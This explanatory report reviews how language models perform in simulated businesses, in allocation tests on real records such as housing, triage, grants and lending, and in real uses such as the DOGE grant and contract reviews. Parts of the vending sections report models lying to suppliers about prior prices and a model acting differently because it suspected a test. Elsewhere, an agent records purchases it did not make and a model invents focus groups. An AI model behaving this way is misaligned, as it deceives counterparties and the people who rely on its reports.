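Growth usually slowed as the businesses got older. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew by less per day in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher storage and visit costs used up most of the increase. In one run, it visited a campus machine on two consecutive days. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four items to the machine, which had earned about 5 yuan since the first visit.

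Kimi also didn't adjust its orders to its stock. Between days 136 and 169 it placed the same order for 21 products six times. Some of them had sold nothing in that period, and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of one product when Kimi ordered 80 more. These cases suggest that a habit that did little harm at first does more harm in a larger business. But Shi and colleagues didn't vary the size of the business, and the seasons changed during the run, so their comparison can't show that growth caused the slowdown.

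### The Vending-Bench 2 standings

The best-known business simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, made by the AI safety company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year, trying to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, and deals with late deliveries, suppliers who try to cheat, and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs averages five or six runs per model. These were the leading scores on 24 September 2026, drawn from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

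| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The leaderboard gives a margin of error of about $1,100 for Astra and $2,100 for Opus 5, so the order from third place down is uncertain. The scores also exclude model fees, which for a year of running the machine were $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

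Even Astra may be far from the best possible result. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to the research group Epoch AI. That figure is calculated rather than taken from a person's actual play, and the standings include no simple rule for comparison.

Newer models aren't always better at this task. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from 15 November. Fable bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It also suspected it was being tested and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went out of business, it thought this was a trap. It's therefore hard to know whether its caution came from poor judgement about stock or from its beliefs about the test, or if it would run a real shop the same way.

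The scores depend on conduct as well as judgement. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched a price that Opus had invented. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers. A company that forbade such lies might get lower profits from these models than the table suggests. However, Astra had the highest score and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

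### From breakdowns to lapses

Early in 2025, models often failed at basic tasks. In *Vending-Bench*, the first version of the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). But every model had runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

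Later models stayed on task but trusted suppliers too much. In one case described in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before agreeing on the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also bought cans of soda for $2.40. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the time, just over $8,000, which was about half of what Astra later made.

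Complete breakdowns now seem rare among leading models. All 14 model runs in *OutfitterBench* lasted the whole season, and all 15 in *AutoVend* ended with more than their starting capital. The newest models may also be less passive than GPT-5.4 was in EnterpriseArena, but that study did not include them.

The remaining error is a tendency to get something right once and not apply it later. In a small example from *AutoVend*, GLM-5.3-Flash tried on day 163 to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. The system rejected the plan, and GLM sent the three units to one machine. On day 168 it submitted the same impossible plan and made the same repair. DeepSeek similarly lost track of its cleaning rule, and Luna lost track of its plan for cheaper chairs.

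Some of this is a problem of memory rather than judgement. In *OutfitterBench*, each day began as a new session, and a model saw its older notes only if it looked them up, so Luna may not have found its earlier plan. Memory can't explain the cleaning errors, because the cleaning rule was in the instructions every day. It also can't explain Sol's error with the lantern, because Sol had just looked up the first booking.

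Valuation errors are also still common. Opus 5.5 charged too little, and Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 stocked or ordered too little. These recent Claude models all seem to have been too cautious, though the evidence comes from three different simulations and the cause is unknown. Such caution may also do more or less harm with simulated customers than it would with real ones. Andon Labs has begun testing models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models start businesses. The first businesses listed had each made between zero and four sales, and all had lost money.

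## Tests on the records of real allocation decisions

Researchers also test models on the files of past applicants or patients. They ask a model to rank or select people from the files, then compare the result with what an agency recorded, which may be an official score, a committee's verdict, a caseworker's decision or what later happened to the person. Unlike the customers in a simulated shop, whose behavior is set by its designers, real applicants leave questions blank and have problems that no designer thought of, so these tests show how models handle such cases.

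### Why the records are not an answer key

An official score reflects a policy that may be poor, and committees and reviewers disagree with one another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers of the same application (0 would mean no relation), in a study of 2,267 British grant applications. Front-line staff also make mistakes. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the most urgent cases.

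Later outcomes look more objective, but past decisions helped to produce them. Suppose that 40% of a certain type of family come back to the attention of child-protection workers if they get no help, and 10% do if they get help. If workers helped 80% of these families, the records will show a rate of

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

A program that learns from these records will rate such families as fairly safe, and an agency that relies on it may refuse help to the next such family, even though its risk without help is 40%. One remedy is to train the program only on families who got no help. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the workers' choices and the families' risk.

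Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write prediction programs for records of this kind. Without a hint, the six older models never made the correction for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models, added in September 2026, made it in 23% of child-welfare programs and 2% of healthcare programs. In 57% of their child-welfare replies, the newer models mentioned the problem but didn't correct for it in the program. Some stated that they were predicting risk under past practice, and their programs were correct for that different purpose. When the prompt described how decisions affect outcomes, the newer models almost always made the correction.

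### Ranking households for housing

St. Louis has far fewer places in supported housing than households that need them. Federal policy requires agencies to consider vulnerability when they set priorities, so staff use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns a household's answers into a score. Critics say it oversimplifies complex needs and is biased against some groups. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave models the questionnaire answers of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people from 2021 to 2024, and turned the models' choices into rankings.

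1. Pick about 40% of all possible pairs of households at random. The 698 families form 243,253 pairs, so this means about 97,000 comparisons.
2. For each pair, have the model choose one household for transitional housing, which is long-term and scarce, and the other for an emergency shelter.
3. Imagine a walker who moves from household to household, heading towards those that won comparisons against the one the walker is leaving.
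4. Rank the households by how much time the walker spends at each. A win over a household that often wins counts for more than a win over one that usually loses.

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each of two models. The table gives rank correlations.

| | Llama 3 8B: run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek 7B: run 1 with run 2 | Llama with official score (two runs) | DeepSeek with official score (two runs) |
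|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A family's place in the queue would therefore have depended heavily on which run the agency used. Agreement with the official score was close to zero. Llama's correlations with the score were negative in all six cases, so it tended to rank the households that the score rates as most vulnerable slightly lower.

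The prompt may explain some of the disagreement with the score. It mentioned household need and available resources but contained no instruction to put the most vulnerable first. In a separate test with ten hypothetical pairs of households, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight other models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, only the predicted risk that each household would become homeless again. Seven of the eight favoured the household with the lower risk. Helping those with the best prospects is defensible, but it is the opposite of the local policy.

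The researchers also checked whether each ranking predicted who received intensive housing help. They measured how often a ranking placed a household that got help above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the official score reached 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57, including those based on official scores. No ranking could have predicted the decisions well, because they also depended on which homes were free at the time. Caseworkers also sometimes favour a less vulnerable household that would gain more from the help.

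Both ranking models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and already dated when the study appeared in October 2025. Pokharel and colleagues chose them because the confidential files could not leave the researchers' own computers. The results give reason for caution to an agency that would run a small model for the same reason, but they provide little evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would rank the same households.

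### Circular choices

Some of the instability came from the method, since each run compared a different random selection of pairs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, simulated a judge comparing 30 items. When each run used only 20% of the judge's choices, two rankings had a correlation of about 0.55, although the choices had not changed. But in the St. Louis study, each family took part in about 280 comparisons, which should have been plenty for a consistent judge, so most of the instability there probably came from the models' choices.

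A model can also contradict itself within one run. If it prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can respect all three choices. Three coin tosses would produce such a circle in two of their eight possible outcomes, or a quarter of the time. For a large group, the coefficient of consistency is approximately

ζ = 1 − 4r

where r is the share of all groups of three that form a circle. A judge who never contradicts itself scores 1, and one who tosses coins scores about 0. If 5% of the groups are circular, ζ is about 0.8.

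The 2026 study tested three small models on the St. Louis files and on records of emergency patients. Llama 3 8B contradicted itself least on all four sets of records. Qwen2.5 7B's rankings varied least between runs on all four, but it contradicted itself most on three of them. An agency that checked only one of these properties could choose a model that does worse on the other.

The share of circular choices also stayed roughly constant as the researchers added more people. If the models erred only on close calls, that share should have fallen, because most comparisons in a larger group are not close. The models evidently contradicted themselves on clearer comparisons too. An agency could test for this by having a model compare every pair among 30 cases, which takes only 435 comparisons. Like other tests of consistency, though, this one can't detect a consistent bias.

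The St. Louis prompt forced a choice every time, so allowing ties might remove some contradictions. But when Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested models on invented patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. People expressed indecision more often.

### Lead tests for 136 neighbourhoods

A city with too few blood tests for lead has to choose between places. Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, ranked 136 neighbourhoods in Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C., with a priority score:

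score = 0.5 × P + β × U + γ × H

P is the number of children with raised lead levels per 1,000 tests, U is the percentage of children who haven't been tested, and H is the share of residents with public health insurance. Afane and colleagues set the weight of 0.5 themselves and based the other two on the correlation between public insurance and lead. Their paper gives two versions of this step, so with a correlation of 0.6, γ is 0.3 in the written explanation but 0.6 in the algorithm. The score is therefore a reasoned opinion about need, and different weights could change the order.

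The researchers asked ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5, each in two modes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to research each city and distribute 1,000 test kits. The prompt listed similar factors but supplied no data or weights, so the models had to find the figures themselves. Accuracy was the share of the nine target areas, three per city, that were among a model's three largest allocations for that city.

| Model and mode | Target areas found (of 9) |
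|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, Deep Research | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5, Agent Mode | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, Extended Thinking | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, Deep Research | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deep Research | 2 |

Several models made the same mistakes. In Chicago, none put West Englewood in its top three, although it ranks second on the priority score. In New York, all but ChatGPT's Agent Mode put Mott Haven, or the area that combines it with Hunts Point, in their top three, where lead prevalence is very low compared with the target areas. In Washington, Gemini and Claude's Deep Research mode both left out ZIP code 20011, which has almost twice the prevalence of any other, from their top three. Gemini also allocated 505 of the 1,000 kits to two ZIP codes with below-average prevalence.

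Afane and colleagues report that the models often used outdated figures and relied on articles that called neighbourhoods vulnerable without giving data. The models seem to have favoured places with a reputation for hardship over places with measured lead. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it described public insurance as a strong sign of vulnerability, and more than 40% of residents have it in both of the ZIP codes Gemini favoured. Even so, leaving out the area with by far the highest prevalence is hard to justify.

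The accuracy figures don't measure how well the models divided the kits, because a target area counted as found whether it got 49 kits or 180. The priority score doesn't measure this either. It ranks neighbourhoods, but a good division depends on how many more affected children one additional kit would help find in each place.

### Screening research proposals

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test on 959 proposals to an Indian funding programme. A committee had sent 323 of them to peer review and rejected the rest. The researchers compared a language model with a much simpler program that searched for keywords from hand-written lists.

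| | Kept, of the 323 the committee sent on | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword method | 255 (78.95%) | 68 | 115 |
| Language model | 148 (45.82%) | 175 | 96 |

The two kinds of mistake have different costs. A weak proposal that gets through takes up reviewers' time, but they can still reject it. A good proposal that the filter excludes never reaches an expert, so nobody is likely to discover the mistake. If a needless review costs 1 unit and a wrongful exclusion costs k units, the total costs are

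keyword method: 115 + 68k
language model: 96 + 175k

The language model does better than the keyword method only if k is below 19/107, or about 0.18, which means treating a needless review as more than five times as bad as losing a good proposal. The agency could also skip screening and send everything to peer review, which would result in 636 needless reviews. That would be better than using the language model if k is above about 3.1, and better than the keyword method if k is above about 7.7. A funder that considers a lost proposal ten times as bad as a needless review shouldn't use either filter.

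These figures don't show that language models in general are too strict. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the model, and they added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, which may have caused some of the wrongful exclusions. Thelwall and colleagues criticise the study for not explaining its methods in detail. The keyword lists may also have suited this programme unusually well, since the paper doesn't report testing them on a separate set of proposals.

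In their own test, Thelwall and colleagues asked for scores instead of a yes or no. They used six open-weight models that could run inside the funder's secure system, and averaged up to ten scores per application. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the funding panels was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. However, the panel members had all seen the reviewers' scores, which probably brought their opinions closer together. The model was also given only two sections of each application.

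Gemma's average score was higher than the reviewers' in all four funding rounds, ranging from 4.61 to 4.86 out of 6, compared with 4.09 to 4.37. Its scores also varied much less between applications. The higher average doesn't matter if the funder uses the scores only to rank applications, but with a fixed pass mark, too many would pass.

### Urgency in the emergency department

Nurses in American emergency departments commonly give each patient a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (can wait). *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) turned 9,368 records from a Boston hospital into short case descriptions and asked five models to assign the level. The models matched the nurse's level in 35–44% of cases and came within one level in 83–93%.

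All five models assigned level 1 less often than the nurses did. Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the nurses best, assigned it to 1.6% of patients, while the nurses assigned it to 16.8%. It assigned level 2 to 78% of the nurses' level 1 patients. The researchers had deliberately included extra patients from the rarer levels. Some of the disagreements may be due to mistakes by the nurses. The nurses could also see how a patient looked, breathed and walked, while the models had only a few lines of text.

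*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) notes that underrating a patient's urgency can delay treatment and raise the risk of death, while overrating it can overload the department and harm other patients. A needless urgent rating is therefore more harmful than a needless peer review.

Young and Matthews also made a second version of nearly every case, changing only the patient's gender and first name. They had invented the first names because the records contain none. In a further test, they removed name, age and gender from both versions. This should leave two identical texts, so any difference between the answers should be noise.

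| Model | Level changed after the swap | Level changed with those details removed | Woman rated less urgent, per case of man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treat a change in more than 5% of pairs as a sign that a model is sensitive to gender. The second column suggests this threshold is too low for several models. Nemotron changed its answer even more often when there was no gender to respond to, so its 43.8% is probably mostly noise.

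The direction of the changes is better evidence. The ratio of 2.15 means that DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8%. Noise would have produced roughly equal shares, so this is a bias. The bias could easily have been missed in a comparison of hospital admissions, because women and men whom DeepSeek placed at the same level were admitted at nearly the same rates.

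### Names on a bank statement

In lending, bias can enter before anyone decides on the loan. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications, a job that includes identifying money from abroad. The researchers added transfers to a bank statement and changed only the payer's name. On average, seven models labelled transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7% of the time. When the payer was a company, translating its invented name into another language raised the share of transfers labelled foreign by an average of 64.9 percentage points.

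A foreign-language name is weak evidence of where a payment came from, especially when the added transfers were labelled ACH, a network that mainly moves money between American accounts. If a lender asks for extra documents whenever an agent reports foreign money, applicants whose relatives or employers have foreign-language names would have to provide more paperwork for the same income. A specialised set of tools and instructions reduced Gemini's gap for company names from 88 to 60 points.

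## Models used in real shops, grant reviews and contract reviews

Pokharel and colleagues' rankings did not affect anyone's housing in St. Louis, since the agency had already made its decisions. In other cases, models have spent real money, and officials have cancelled real grants and contracts after asking a model about them. Reports of these cases contain events that few test designers would think of, such as an office craze for metal cubes. But each case happened once, under one set of conditions, so a report can show that an error is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how common it is or whether a person in the same job would have done better. Finding out whether a person would have done better requires a comparison group, such as a similar shop with a human manager.

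### An office shop that sold below cost

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

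The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, orders for metal cubes rose sharply, and the model quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the model bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who talked it into them and gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

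One discount gave 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of the customers. This amounted to a price cut for nearly everyone, so the shop would lose money on anything priced less than a third above its cost (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). When an employee questioned the discount, the model agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Models in the simulated businesses also had trouble sticking to correct conclusions.

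Most of these errors favoured the customer. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also passed up a sale that would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85. The customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model only said it would keep the request in mind.

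The customers were also unusual, because they worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make the model misbehave. A shop with ordinary customers might have lost less.

### Better results from many changes at once

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic and Andon Labs had made many changes by then:

- newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5
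- stock records that always showed what each item had cost
- software for tracking customers, a web browser, and links for collecting payment before placing an order
- an instruction to research the price and delivery time before quoting either
- a second agent that acted as chief executive, and a third that made branded clothing and other goods
- another machine in San Francisco, and new ones in New York and London

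They kept adjusting the system throughout, so the phases were not clearly separated. The staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that made some tungsten cubes profitable. Nobody can therefore say how much of the improvement came from the better models. Anthropic considers the research step one of the most effective changes. This is plausible, because quoting prices without research had caused the worst losses, but nobody measured the step's effect separately.

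After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it, so the fall in discounts is misleading on its own. The chief executive also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic concluded that it had many of the same blind spots. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that asking the same model for a numerical estimate again mostly repeated its error.

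The agents still made poor deals. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large January onion order in advance, they readily supported the deal at a provisional price. That price was the middle of one supplier's range and included no charge for the risk that onions would become more expensive. The agents dropped the plan when another employee mentioned a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

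Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the old and new setups. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the newspaper's remark that the machine gave away a PlayStation. Even a careful comparison of the two setups could only have measured the combined effect of all the changes. To measure the effect of each change, Anthropic would have had to make one change at a time or run different combinations in its various offices.

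### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. In April 2026, the local news site SFist (2026) reported on a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. It got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

After four months the boutique was down $62,000, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which draws on reporting by the magazine *Inc.* The agent had bought 1,000 toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, stocked too many candles, and often reordered products that weren't selling. It also gave employees days off even when this meant closing the shop.

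Those purchases look like mistakes, but the loss is weak evidence about the agent's judgement. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so if the $62,000 includes rent, rent accounts for nearly half of it. The whole lease will cost $270,000, far more than the agent's budget. The founders told reporters they didn't expect the shop to make much money. A human manager with the same lease might also have lost money, and we can't tell how much of the loss was avoidable without comparing the two.

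The company's café in Stockholm runs on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The Hustle reports that by mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of just over $21,000 and taken in about $5,700. New cafés usually spend before they earn, so this too is hard to interpret. The orders are easier to judge. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones, which keep longer but don't suit the fresh sandwiches they were meant for.

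Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is much more positive about the original vending business. In Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), he said that after a year he didn't think people could run it much better. He gave no accounts or human-run machine for comparison, and his company makes its money testing AI systems. He also said that the agents do better in simpler businesses.

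A trial at the magazine *Fortune* supports that last point. About 25 journalists asked another Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. The night before the event, it ordered everything in a rush. Petersson said this happened because the agent does well with one task but struggles with a hundred at once.

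### Humanities grants and a yes-or-no question

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Scholars and their associations sued, and the court obtained emails, spreadsheets and testimony that show how officials had used ChatGPT. Judge Colleen McMahon described the process in her ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

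1. The agency's staff rated each grant's connection to subjects that the new administration opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The ratings were low, medium, high or not applicable.
2. Justin Fox, an official at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up that year, looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable".
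3. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants, about 1,160 in all, and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to start with yes or no and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters.
4. Fox combined the answers with the staff's ratings to make the lists of grants to cancel.

Fox didn't define DEI in the prompt and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

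Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong on any ordinary definition of DEI. One project studied how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT described the project fairly accurately but labelled it DEI, though nothing in its explanation had to do with diversity. Another project aimed to digitise flap books, which have parts that readers lift, without losing their interactive features. ChatGPT connected it to DEI because it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, later agreed in testimony that this mischaracterised the grant.

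Other answers are harder to call errors. ChatGPT also answered "yes" for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a plan to digitise African-American newspapers. Both projects concern minorities, so "yes" is a defensible answer to whether they relate "at all" to DEI. The officials were wrong to treat such a broad connection as a reason to cancel a grant, because much of the humanities deals with particular peoples and cultures, and Congress had told the agency to support work on minority communities.

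The answer format may have caused further errors. A language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation that follows a "yes" can only justify that answer. If the model weighed the evidence at all, it had to do so before it began the reply.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and so provided them. This is possible, and Huang's experiments showed that some later models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. But if Fox submitted each description in a new conversation, the earlier requests couldn't have influenced the model's answers. Fox could have tested for a tendency to say yes by also asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI and counting the contradictory answers.

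We also can't estimate an error rate from the examples in a court ruling, because a judge picks them to explain a decision. A handful of absurd answers among 1,160 could come from a model that was wrong 1% of the time or half the time. To estimate the rate, several people would have to answer the same questions for a random sample of the 1,160, using a definition of DEI and without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

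A more accurate model might not have saved many of the grants. The officials listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared only about 40 from the previous administration. Adam Wolfson, another senior official at the agency, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were also looking for grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald asked them to spare the projects whose explanations on the spreadsheet showed no link to DEI, but they refused, so even a correct "no" from ChatGPT did not protect a grant.

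### Responsibility for the cancellations

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, according to SDNY Blog, which covers the court. She also found no evidence that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense, the Miami Herald reported.

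McMahon's order requires the government to withdraw the cancellations but not to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July. On 5 August, McMahon ordered it to set aside 2.5% of the money in case the scholars' lawyers win a claim for fees. The case was still open in late August, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its page *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

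The ruling settles who was legally responsible, subject to the appeal, but not how well language models classify grants. The officials would have had no authority to cancel the grants even if all of ChatGPT's answers had been right.

### Contracts misread as $34 million each

A few weeks before the grant cancellations, another DOGE employee, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia, used language models to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals. He started work on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version of his program the next day. The program used a model in two passes, first to extract details such as a contract's total value and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

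The non-profit news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the results. The models had misread the value of about 1,100 contracts as $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total. Some of these contracts were worth as little as $35,000. Counting repeated values would have revealed the problem, because 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to have the same price.

ProPublica's analysis of the prompts found two causes of the wrong contract values. Sometimes the program gave the model an outdated version of a contract, which listed a misleadingly large amount. In other cases, the model picked an irrelevant number from the page. Lavingia could have avoided both errors by taking the values from a public database of federal spending, which had accurate figures. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said that the department's staff later corrected them.

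The second pass had deeper problems, because the models received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia blamed this limit on the older OpenAI models the department had under contract. For one contract, the model found none of the requested details but still labeled it "munchable", on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was actually for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. A simple rule sending any contract with missing details to a person would have caught this error.

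The prompt included an instruction to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but no explanation of what a hospital needs to provide that care. The models therefore flagged internet service for the department's offices. This was a bad decision for a hospital system, but the models' interpretation was reasonable, so the fault lies mostly in the instruction.

The prompt also became stricter over time. ProPublica found that the prompt's only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the models had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one passage probably came after a colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. If developers correct only one kind of mistake, they push the program towards the other kind. A fair revision would also have looked at contracts the program had wrongly flagged.

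The prompt, like Fox's, included an instruction to look for DEI but no definition of it, yet the models flagged very few contracts for DEI. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract rarely mention it. Leaving a term undefined therefore doesn't always produce too many positive answers. The result also depends on the rest of the prompt and on the text the model is given.

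ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia and the department both said that staff reviewed contracts before any cancellation. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, and ProPublica also reported a later count of 655 by Democratic members of a Senate committee. The department might have cancelled some of the listed contracts without the program. To measure the program's influence, an investigator would need to compare how often flagged contracts and similar unflagged ones were cancelled.

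### A funder that asked for criticism

GiveWell, a non-profit that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to health programmes in poor countries, has used models in a more limited role. Between May and September 2025, it asked Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro to criticise its own research. A model first summarised the academic literature on a programme. GiveWell then prompted the model to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether its research already covered them, and select the best 15. GiveWell's researchers reviewed the results.

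GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that about 85% of the AI's criticisms were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or rested on misunderstandings. The table shows what the researchers kept.

| Programme | Criticisms | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
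| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | three sets | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

Each programme took about 75 minutes of staff time, so the six new points took at least 75 minutes each to find, before anyone investigated them. That time is well spent if even one point changes a large grant, though GiveWell didn't expect major changes to its grants.

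The models were most useful where GiveWell had read less of the literature. Their output on syphilis included studies that GiveWell's researchers hadn't yet examined. It also covered the risk of reinfection from untreated partners, with research in which fewer than 20% of male partners attended appointments. For one programme, GiveWell assumed that 32% of treated women would catch syphilis again before their next birth. It now says that figure may be too low.

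The numbers that came with the criticisms were much less useful. The models often estimated, without a sound basis, that a problem could reduce a programme's cost-effectiveness by, for example, 15–25%. GiveWell suspects this is because the models couldn't work with its cost-effectiveness calculations, which span several linked spreadsheets. One model also cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, which it had apparently made up, to support a reasonable concern that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems.

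Even a sound criticism can mislead when the prompt asks only for weaknesses. One model pointed out that malnourished children enter treatment when their weight is at its lowest, so some would gain weight without help. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the programme's benefits. But the estimate also leaves out benefits such as antibiotics and medical referrals, and including them should raise it. A funder that corrected only the first problem could end up with an estimate that was too low.

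GiveWell's process limited the damage from bad answers. A mistaken criticism wasted a few minutes of a researcher's time, while a mistaken "yes" in the humanities review could help end someone's grant. An error rate that is acceptable when a model suggests ideas can be too high when its answers help decide what to cancel.

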